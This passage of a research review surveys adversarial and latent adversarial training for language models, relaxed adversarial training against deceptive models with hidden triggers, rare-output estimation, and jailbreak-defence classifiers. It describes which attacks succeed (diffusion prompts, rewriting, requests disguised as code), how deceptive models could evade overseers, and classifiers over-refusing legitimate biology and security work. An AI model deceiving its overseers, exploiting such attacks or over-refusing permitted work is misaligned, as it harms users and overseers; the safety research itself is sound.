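DAT reduced the at-least-one rate from 88% under plain embedding training to 36%, without changing the XSTest score. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 93% to 18%, and the XSTest score fell from 54.4 to 46.4. Most of this gain came from resisting the diffusion attack, whose success rate on Qwen fell from 92% to 14%. Against the other attacks, DAT and embedding training did about equally well on Llama. On Qwen, DAT did somewhat better, lowering the success rate from 14% to 0% for repeated rewriting and from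 11% to 2% for random changes. The result shows that a model can learn to resist a broad family of natural-looking prompts when trained on samples from that family, but it is much weaker evidence about families that the generator doesn't produce.

The results without perturbations support the split into two errors. Training on diffusion prompts alone made the model resistant to the diffusion attack, but attacks that randomly changed the prompt still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on embedding perturbations alone had the opposite effect.

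Training on more prompts also helped. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time with one generated prompt for each harmful answer, and 22% with 16. The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. When the researchers trained on the least effective 16 of each 1,000 instead of the most effective, the attack's success rate rose from 22% to 61%, comparing models that were equally willing to answer harmless requests.

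The table also shows how much an at-least-one rate depends on the list of attacks. Training on the sum with gradient-search prompts left Llama-3-8B with a rate of 15% in the tests for *MIXAT* and 77% here. The requests and the automatic judge differ between the two studies, but the diffusion attack alone accounts for the 77%. An at-least-one rate is a lower limit on what an attacker with other methods could achieve. The rate also depends on the number of tries. When *MIXAT* drew ten answers to each prompt, more random word choice raised the chance of at least one harmful answer, although the average success rate hardly changed.

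XSTest scores aren't comparable between studies either. The original Llama-3-8B scored 98.0% in one and 66.0% in the other, so the scores can be used to rank methods only within a study.

### One harmful answer or many

DAT varies the prompts, but its adversary, like that in the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues, still pushes the model towards a given harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes training narrow. The adversary mostly produces direct compliance, whereas a successful attack may also get the model to answer in another language, in the voice of a character or as computer code. A model trained to recover from one of these failures may not recover from the others.

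Their adversary has no target answer. It looks for 64 directions v₁, …, v₆₄ at once and tries to make each of them change the model's later processing strongly and in its own way. For each direction, it adds the vector λv_k to the latent states at layer 10 and measures how far the states at layer 20 move. It averages this movement over eight harmful requests to get a vector c_k. The vectors c_k form the columns of a matrix C, and the adversary adjusts the directions to raise the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values:

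$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C) \;\le\; \sum_k \|c_k\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only if the columns are at right angles. Suppose there are two columns of length 1. If they point the same way, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is about 1.41. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. The adversary can therefore raise the norm by making the columns longer or by making their directions more different. Long columns require movements in consistent directions across requests, because opposite movements cancel in the average.

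This objective does not measure harm, but the adversary starts from requests that the model refuses, and a strong, consistent change in the model's processing often stops the refusal. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine steps, and the outputs fell into more groups with different meanings. Training then teaches the model to refuse under every direction and to keep its original behaviour on harmless requests.

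The table shows scores averaged over seven attacks. Each score rates how harmful and useful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, so lower is safer. The last three columns give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harm | Llama-3-8B: harm | Mistral-7B: harm | Qwen: refused | Llama: refused | Mistral: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
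| No worst-case training | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 21.5 | 38.4 | 4.7 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 27.4 | 3.3 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 4.2 |

Much of target-free LAT's gain over targeted LAT, about two thirds of it on Llama, comes from lower scores on an attack that disguises the request as a programming task. The earlier methods hardly reduced that attack's score on any of the models, while target-free LAT reduced it by about two thirds. This fits the argument about narrow targets, since some of the learned directions made the model answer in code. Failures on translated requests were part of the motivation for DAT, but the Qwen scores for these requests were 6.0 with DAT, 6.4 with targeted LAT and 3.7 with target-free LAT. Sampling more prompts, as DAT does, therefore added little protection against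 translation.

Chen and colleagues report average scores but not the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, so the table doesn't show how a model would fare against an attacker who picks the best method for each request. The refusal figures also don't come from a fully independent test, because the training data included 1,000 other harmless requests from the same benchmark.

In a further experiment on Qwen, training on 64 dissimilar directions gave as much robustness as training on 512, and both gave more than a single targeted direction. The researchers conclude that diversity matters more than number. But they didn't train on 64 similar directions, so the comparison with targeted LAT can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of number. The strength λ also needs tuning for each model. They used 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama and Mistral, and a larger value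 on Qwen made the model refuse more harmless requests without making it more robust. They acknowledge that adding vectors covers only straight-line changes near the model's usual states, and that the states real attacks produce probably have a more complicated shape.

### A set without any harmful requests

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, use no harmful requests in training. They apply LAT to 66 short statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and train the model to agree with the desirable ones and disagree with the rest. They reason that a model can take on many characters and that an attack works by bringing out a bad one, so making a good character stable should protect against requests the model never saw in training.

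On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of a gradient search fell from 27% to 0%, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request fell from 25% to 3%. LAT on thousands of harmful requests did about equally well, but it lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 45.8%, while the personality method lowered it only to 73.7%. Training took 5 to 10 minutes. On several other collections of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The content of the statements also mattered. With the desired reactions reversed, one rewriting attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% against the original model.

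The method did little for Llama-2-7B, where the gradient search still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 40%. Llama-3-8B was resistant, but it also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, almost as many as the 99.6% with LAT. A model that refuses nearly all of these requests has not learned to tell them from harmful ones, although Le and colleagues call this better calibration.

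A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, gives stronger evidence. It trained Qwen3-8B only on the undesirable statements and stopped after 30 steps, when the model was about to lose general ability. Attack success fell to nearly zero, and the model refused 66% of the harmless requests in the same test, compared with 53% before training and 99% after LAT. A general tendency to refuse therefore can't explain most of the robustness. It is less clear why 66 statements should protect against so many attacks. The researchers hypothesize that the model represents good character and avoiding harm in overlapping ways, but the attack results don't test this directly.

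### Do relaxed attacks predict real ones?

Weakness to latent perturbations might indicate weakness to real attacks, even if the latent ball doesn't contain the states those attacks produce. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compares this with safety margins in construction, where engineers may design a building to carry five times its expected load. The comparison is imperfect because a beam that holds five tonnes will also hold one, but a model that withstands a latent perturbation may still fail on a prompt. The connection therefore needs testing.

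Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six that tamper with the model. Two of the six perturb embeddings or latent states, and the others remove some of the weights or briefly retrain the model on harmless text or biology papers. The researchers measured how much each attack raised the model's score on multiple-choice questions.

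Models that were more vulnerable to embedding or latent perturbations also tended to be more vulnerable to the most successful of the five input attacks. Across all 11 attacks, three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. The latent attack also took less compute, with 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while one of the gradient searches over tokens needed at least 5,120 forward passes. When four other attacks were used to predict the success of the most successful input attack, including tampering attacks modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 with input attacks alone to 0.83.

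The connection was weaker for an attack that the UK AI Security Institute developed and kept secret from the rest of the team. Removing weights and retraining on harmless text still predicted its success well, but latent perturbations were less informative. Success under tampering was also a poor predictor of the models' results on a different test of biological knowledge. For resistance to jailbreaks, the researchers had only nine models. They found no reliable correlation between tampering and the standard input attacks, although tampering did correlate well with a private multi-turn attack.

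The 65 versions are also not fully independent, since nearly all are snapshots from eight training runs. Only one of the eight methods used LAT. If developers train a model directly against latent perturbations, a low success rate for those perturbations may partly reflect that training and could be a poorer guide to how well other attacks work.

LAT brought no clear benefit in this comparison. After one forgetting method, the model answered 26% of the biology questions correctly, which rose to 34% under the best input attack and 57% under the best tampering attack. With LAT added, it answered 32%, 39% and 64% correctly. The attacks recovered about as much knowledge with LAT as without it, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT made forgetting more durable.

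Brief retraining gave the best cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the secret attack in 60. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, says that LAT helped but did not solve the problem as he had hoped, and recommends making models resistant to retraining instead. Retraining is a real attack on a model whose weights are public, but it is another relaxation when people can reach the model only through prompts. In that case, it may expose some failures that no prompt can trigger.

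## Can a description of an input replace the input?

RSA-2048 is a large number from a public factoring contest, the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can recognise such an input with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to write one. Even an adversary that completely understands the model can't produce an input that makes it misbehave, so training has nothing to correct. If someone later publishes the factors, the model will misbehave on inputs that contain them.

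Paul Christiano devised this example, and Evan Hubinger built on it in the 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Hubinger worries about deceptive models, which appear to share their developers' aims during training but act on other aims in use. Such a model could wait for any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. One of Hubinger's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, so an adversary can at least prove that a triggering input exists, but in 2019 nobody could prove that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

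### Describing the input

Christiano's answer is to give the adversary an easier job. Instead of writing an input, it offers a pseudo-input, a description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. This is relaxed adversarial training. (Latent perturbations are a practical descendant of the idea.)

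Christiano sets two conditions for a useful collection of pseudo-inputs:

- The model can still avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

Meeting one of these conditions makes the other harder to meet, because allowing more descriptions helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. Hubinger explains that "an input that contains X" should count as a valid description, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" should not. By definition, any model behaves badly on inputs that fit the second description, so no training could remove the failure.

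Acceptable behaviour also has to satisfy two conditions:

- Developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average.
- Requiring acceptable behaviour at all times doesn't make a hard task much harder.

For example, if a model's input contains the factors of RSA-2048, giving a wrong answer is acceptable, but starting to sabotage its developers is not. Hubinger suggests the standard might include not deceiving people and accepting correction from them.

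### Weighing descriptions by their probability

In the simplest version of the scheme, the model receives a penalty whenever the overseer finds its behaviour unacceptable on the adversary's description. This treats a bizarre situation as seriously as a likely one, and someone has to decide in advance which descriptions to allow. Hubinger therefore takes into account how likely each description is to apply. Let x be an input that the system receives in use, let α(x) mean that the description α fits x, and let C(M, x) mean that the model M behaves unacceptably on x. The score is

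$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha(x))\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

Training uses the product of the overseer's estimates of these two probabilities as the penalty. Since one failure may be enough for a catastrophe, the probabilities can cover the system's whole period of use instead of a single input. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the factors of RSA-2048 ever reach the system, and the model is certain to misbehave when they do, the penalty is 0.1%.

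This weighting handles unrealizable inputs differently. A description that can never apply has probability 0 and adds nothing to the score, so developers don't have to draw a sharp boundary around the uncertainty set. However, they need good estimates of what the system will encounter.

Even with perfect estimates, the score can be too low. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that the description fits and the model fails:

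$$P(\alpha(x))\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big) = P\big(\alpha(x)\text{ and }C(M,x)\big) \;\le\; P\big(C(M,x)\big)$$

The inequality holds because this event is part of the event that the model fails. It holds for every description, so even the best description can't give a score above the true chance of failure. The best score equals that chance when some description covers every failure, apart from failures of probability zero.

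The essay originally said the description also had to fit only failures. A reader corrected this with the example of a description that fits every input. Its probability is 1, and the chance of failure given that it holds is the overall chance of failure, so the score is exact.

The score can be much too low when failures have many separate triggers. Suppose that 100 triggers each occur in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, never together, and that each always causes a failure. The true chance of failure is 1%. If the adversary can describe only one trigger at a time, the score is 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Training the model to ignore 99 of the triggers would lower the true chance of failure to 0.01%, but the score would stay the same.

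A broader description helps. Suppose all the triggers are long numbers and 20% of inputs contain a long number. The chance of failure on those inputs is 5%, and 0.2 × 0.05 gives the correct 1%. But the overseer has to work out the 5% without knowing which numbers are dangerous. With the description "any input", the overseer has to estimate the entire risk without help. Hubinger considers dropping the adversary and asking for this estimate directly. He sees two reasons to keep the adversary. A specific description can make the overseer's question easier, and developers can train the adversary by rewarding it for describing inputs on which failure is likely.

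### What the overseer has to know

In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary and the overseer are both amplified versions of the model. In the simplest case, each is a person who can consult the model while answering a question. The overseer has to state probabilities about mathematical facts, which ordinary probability theory doesn't handle well. Hubinger suggests instead asking the overseer for the most it would pay for a contract that returns $1 if the description applies and the model fails, and gives a full refund if the description never applies.

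The overseer can't test the model on inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, so it has to predict the model's behaviour by other means. Hubinger gives a reason to think this is possible. If the model has no way to recognise a condition, the condition shouldn't affect its behaviour, and the overseer can ignore it. If the model can recognise the condition, its amplified version should have information about it too.

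An overseer built from a deceptive model might hide that model's failures, so developers could build the overseer from an earlier version that they trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from its earlier self. Just before the 1,000th step, the overseer runs a binary search over the versions saved since the trusted one. It needs about ten checks to find the first version that behaves unacceptably, and developers then retrain from the version before it. The search works only if the behaviour persists once it has appeared.

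A trustworthy overseer is still not enough. If ε is the highest chance of failure that developers will tolerate, the scheme also needs the following:

1. When the overseer puts the chance of failure below ε, it really is below ε.
2. For every model whose chance of failure is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
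4. Training can find a good model whose chance of failure the overseer confidently puts below ε.

Hubinger expects the overseer to start out uncertain, which makes bad models easier to catch because the adversary only has to raise a plausible suspicion. But the same uncertainty counts against good models, so the overseer needs positive evidence that a safe model is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical requirement.

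An uncertain overseer can also make the score overstate the risk rather than understate it. The score can't exceed the true risk if the overseer's probabilities are correct, but an overseer that overestimates them will give a good model a high score, which causes the usual problems of an oversized uncertainty set.

### Is proposing a trigger harder than checking for it?

One reader of *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* objected that the adversary has a much harder job than the model. The adversary has to propose a situation in advance, whereas the model only has to recognise it when it occurs. In computer science, finding a solution is usually harder than checking one, as with factoring. Before a situation occurs, the model may not even contain any sign that it would misbehave in that situation.

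According to the reader, Hubinger replied in conversation by distinguishing two kinds of failure. If a model is waiting for a trigger, that trigger has already been chosen, and the model should contain some trace of it. An adversary that can read the model's internals then only has to find the trigger rather than invent it. For RSA-2048, this means finding the rule "misbehave on seeing the factors", which is far easier than factoring the number.

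The reply doesn't cover models that behave well only because they lack some information or haven't reasoned long enough. Such a model may contain no plan to misbehave but could form one once in use, after learning something new. The essay calls this suboptimality alignment. The adversary would have to foresee both the new situation and the conclusions the model would draw from it. The reader asked how serious this problem is for the scheme, and the discussion doesn't settle it.

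Another reader worried that training against the overseer's verdict would teach a model to look acceptable, making its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the verdict only has to be reliable until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, the danger is ordinary overfitting, which he considers solvable, where the model learns to satisfy the test without meeting its purpose. He hoped to use the verdict to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, such as a concern only with short-term results. He later told the first reader that he preferred to inspect the model for such a property directly, without pseudo-inputs.

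### Everything depends on transparency

Each of these answers assumes that the overseer can see what is happening inside the model. Hubinger concludes that the scheme should mostly work if a good model can be transparent enough to prove itself acceptable without losing much performance, and that otherwise it has little chance. The overseer would need to know four things in particular:

- which facts about the world the model uses
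- which factors most affect its decisions
- how it would behave on inputs that nobody can write
- what goal it pursues, if it searches among possible plans

Developers could get this information by inspecting the finished model, rewarding transparency during training, or choosing a design that is easier to understand. The standard is very high, because the overseer should have more information about the model's internal workings than the model does.

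At least one leading research team has since stopped pursuing complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his Google DeepMind team's move to more practical work that it could test on current models. He drew on Anthropic's research into a Claude model's awareness of tests, where simply steering the model's activations worked better than complex methods.

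This change doesn't show that relaxed adversarial training is impossible, because the overseer needs to rule out only unacceptable behaviour, not explain everything. But a partial understanding of the model would help with some of the scheme's requirements more than others. An unreliable tool can still help the adversary by flagging a suspicious trigger, but it can't justify the confidence that a model has no hidden trigger, which Hubinger's most critical requirement depends on.

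### Failures with nothing to describe

Some failures may have no trigger at all. Suppose a model behaves unacceptably at random, with the same small probability at every step. If developers initially consider every value of this probability equally likely and then see n steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million steps without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next million is about 50%. To limit that chance to 1%, developers would have to stop after about 10,000 further steps. If a catastrophe takes two failures instead of one, Hubinger's approximation squares the probability, so 1% becomes 0.01%. These figures assume that conditions are the same in deployment as in training, but a deceptive model would look for differences between the two.

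Developers would therefore like to estimate very small probabilities of failure without waiting for a failure or describing its trigger. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano has worked, has studied this problem. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods that don't rely on running a model on concrete inputs that cause failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. As a simple stand-in for catastrophe, they used the event that the model gives a chosen token its highest score and so outputs it. They used eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each distribution and model, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked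 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for the chosen token to appear by chance in most cases.

### Searching for examples

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution and t is the rare output, then

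$$P_{x\sim p}\big[M(x)=t\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in a million produces t, and q makes each such input 100,000 times as likely. About 10% of the samples then produce t, but each of those samples is weighted by 1/100,000, so the estimate is still one in a million.

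One version of the method uses gradients to determine which tokens to make more common at each position, treating the positions separately. The second version, adapted from the jailbreak search GCG, takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time. It can account for combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling only works if it finds inputs that produce the rare output, so it would fail on the RSA-2048 model for the same reason adversarial training does.

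### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's other methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extend it to rare events. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before it calculates its output scores.
2. Split each activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated.
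3. Combine every part along that direction with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activation vectors.
4. Count the share of these vectors that would produce the rare output.

Suppose the output occurs only when both pieces have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have the unusual value along the chosen direction and about 6.6 have the unusual remainder, but probably none has both. Pairing every value along the direction with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, about 43 of which have both. The estimated probability of the output is therefore one in 100 million, which is correct if the pieces are independent.

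But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the two pieces be x and |x|. They are uncorrelated, yet x = 1 never occurs with |x| = 0. Combining pieces from different inputs produces this pair one time in nine. Like interval bounds, the method can therefore report failures that no input could cause.

### How well do the estimates work?

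Wu and Hilton measured errors by the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. If this ratio is r, the error score is

$$r - \ln r - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. This asymmetry makes sense for safety, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

Importance sampling gave the best results. The version that changes each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version worked better on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

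Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 binary digits. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives its probability, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) likewise argued that examining a model's internals is more promising for rare catastrophes, such as one caused by a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

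The error score in these experiments is undefined when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that developers wouldn't know these probabilities in practice. They propose an error score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

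They also developed a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It fits a distribution to the model's activations, draws samples from it, and discards those furthest from producing the chosen token. It then copies the remaining samples, changes the copies at random without letting them cross back over the cutoff, and repeats. If half of the samples survive each round, reaching the rare output after 30 rounds implies a probability of about one in a billion.

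On the same benchmark, this method had less overall bias than quadratic logit decomposition, which usually overestimated the rarest events. When errors in both directions were weighted about equally, this method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, which is a serious failure if it leads developers to conclude that a model is safe.

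Unrealizable states remain a problem for the new method. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that its extreme activations may not match any sequence of tokens, and that its fitted distribution can miss connections between activations. They describe the results as evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as a guarantee. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. An output with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

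### What estimation would replace

In relaxed adversarial training, an adversary proposes a description and an overseer judges two probabilities. A good estimator would calculate the overall chance of failure without an adversary or an overseer. This is like scoring the description "any input", for which the score is exact, but with a calculation in place of the overseer's judgement. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, developers can also train the model to lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that lowering an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because the model is trained on the failures that the search finds. They also propose lowering an estimate made from activations, which would be a new method because it needs no failing input, but they don't test it.

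Current estimators are far from ready for this job. The experiments used models with at most four layers, inputs whose tokens were independent, and failures of a single token. A real catastrophe would more likely involve a long text or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could judge more complicated outputs, for example by checking whether code contains bugs. That model's mistakes would then affect the estimate.

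Other work removes some of these limits but not all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question many times. The method handles complete answers, but the question is fixed, so it doesn't estimate the risk from unknown inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a calculation without any samples can beat random sampling on simple, wide networks. These networks are untrained, however, and a hidden trigger would be learned in training. Outperforming sampling has been the Alignment Research Center's main goal since 2025, according to Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025).

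Even with better estimators, someone would still have to choose the distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest detecting a deceptive model by using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the system could receive in use. They add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that a harmless model could never meet it by accident.

RSA-2048 shows how hard this could be. Its prime factors have about 300 digits each, so a string of random digits of the right length contains one of them with a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The estimator would have to distinguish this probability from zero, but the experiments only tested probabilities down to one in a billion. This probability would also be a poor measure of the risk in use, because people may paste the factors into prompts every day once someone publishes them. A distribution that gives the factors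 a realistic probability would solve this problem, but developers would have to think of the trigger before they could build it.

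## Does any well-defined set contain the catastrophic failures?

The set of all possible prompts is well defined and contains every failure that a single prompt can trigger. Worst-case training over it can still miss catastrophes because nobody has an exact test for whether an output is catastrophic, many outputs that are harmless alone can do harm together, and the adversary may be unable to find the prompts that trigger failures.

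### Catastrophe has no exact definition

Researchers who want to train against catastrophes have to pick something simpler that people can recognise. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses injuries in fiction. The system reads three sentences of a story and adds one more, in which nobody may be injured. A language model proposes sentences, and a classifier rejects those that seem to contain an injury. An injury that gets past the classifier counts as a catastrophe.

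Even this simple stand-in needed a careful rule. A sentence counts as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would expect. The injury must have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also count.

Ziegler and colleagues report that two people applying the rule disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary stories and 10.2% of those written to fool the classifier. "You didn't look so good last time I saw you" may refer to an injury or to a night of drinking. In another story, a man promises to send a message about the weather if he wounds his enemy. The new sentence is a text message that forecasts snow, which implies an injury without describing one.

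The classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

1. Contractors wrote stories on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They had to include an injury and get the score below 5%.
2. GPT-3 reworded these stories, and the researchers kept the versions that still got a low score.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

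People checked the label of every new story. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the adversary, but they had no automatic way to tell when it had succeeded, because a program that recognised injuries better than the classifier would have been a better classifier.

The table shows how many minutes contractors needed, on average, to find one failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
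|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

Training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, but half an hour is still a low barrier. On 100,033 new stories that were not designed as attacks, the classifiers before and after training each missed two of 2,447 injuries. The estimated share of injurious sentences in the filtered output fell from 3.0 to 2.2 in 100,000, but the uncertainty in both figures is far larger than that difference.

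Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases like the message about snow. One of the researchers looked for something worse and, after about an hour with the tool, got the fully trained classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The rest of the sentence is about camouflaged ships and espionage. The contractors' instructions rewarded low scores rather than severe injuries, so training had included few examples this blatant. The team later said that the project had fallen well short of its goal, and suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries.

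### Letting people define the set

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which human agreement defines the set. The task is to tell birds from bicycles, and the uncertainty set is

$$U = \{x : \text{every judge calls } x \text{ a bird, or every judge calls } x \text{ a bicycle}\}$$

An attacker has full access to the model and may submit any picture, without having to stay within a set radius of a starting image. The model may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. A single confident mistake on a picture in U defeats it. To stop a model from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The main prize goes to the first model that remains undefeated for 90 days.

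This set includes rotations, new photographs and every other kind of change that norm balls leave out, but it excludes disputed cases. A similar rule for injuries would probably include the exploding heart and exclude the night of drinking, which is a reasonable way to separate blatant failures from arguable ones.

But Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably label almost any picture of them, and they note that avoiding all confident mistakes may be possible only on unambiguous tasks. Non-experts can't tell whether a page of chemistry would help someone build a weapon, and experts may disagree. People are also too slow to guide the search, as they were with paraphrases.

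### A cautious stand-in

Developers may not need an exact definition. Let C be the outputs that really are catastrophic and S a broader collection that is easier to describe. If S contains all of C, then

$$P(\text{output in } C) \;\le\; P(\text{output in } S)$$

so a system that almost never produces anything in S almost never causes a catastrophe. This is an outer relaxation of the definition of failure. Its cost is the harmless material in S that the system also has to avoid. Ziegler and colleagues were cautious in this way when they rejected every sentence with a score above about 0.2%. That threshold threw out about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones, because the language model could always propose another sentence.

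In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe S in words. Their "constitution" lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes thousands of requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and reword them or add known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and can stop it partway through.

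Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype guarded by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests. A later version refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power.

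A cautious stand-in can block many more harmless requests when harmful and harmless cases are hard to separate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. The classifier still blocks work on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use the model for much of their research.

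Cybersecurity causes a different problem because the same request can be harmful or legitimate, depending on who is making it and with whose permission. Writing code that exploits a software flaw, for example, can be a crime or a routine security test. No set of texts can include the harmful request and leave out an identically worded legitimate one. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual uses" that help both attackers and defenders, and benign uses. For now, its classifiers are meant to block both versions of such a request, and they also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin.

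The boundary also moves over time. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates how serious a jailbreak is by what an attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak that got a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have rated as severe. The same output would rate as harmless today, because security scanners now detect the flaw.

People can also disagree about whether a failure has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

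A written stand-in can therefore work well for a narrow danger that experts can describe. But nobody can prove that S contains all of C when C has no definition, and a list of categories protects only against the kinds of catastrophe its writers thought of.

### Harm from harmless parts

Even a perfect test for single outputs would miss some harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

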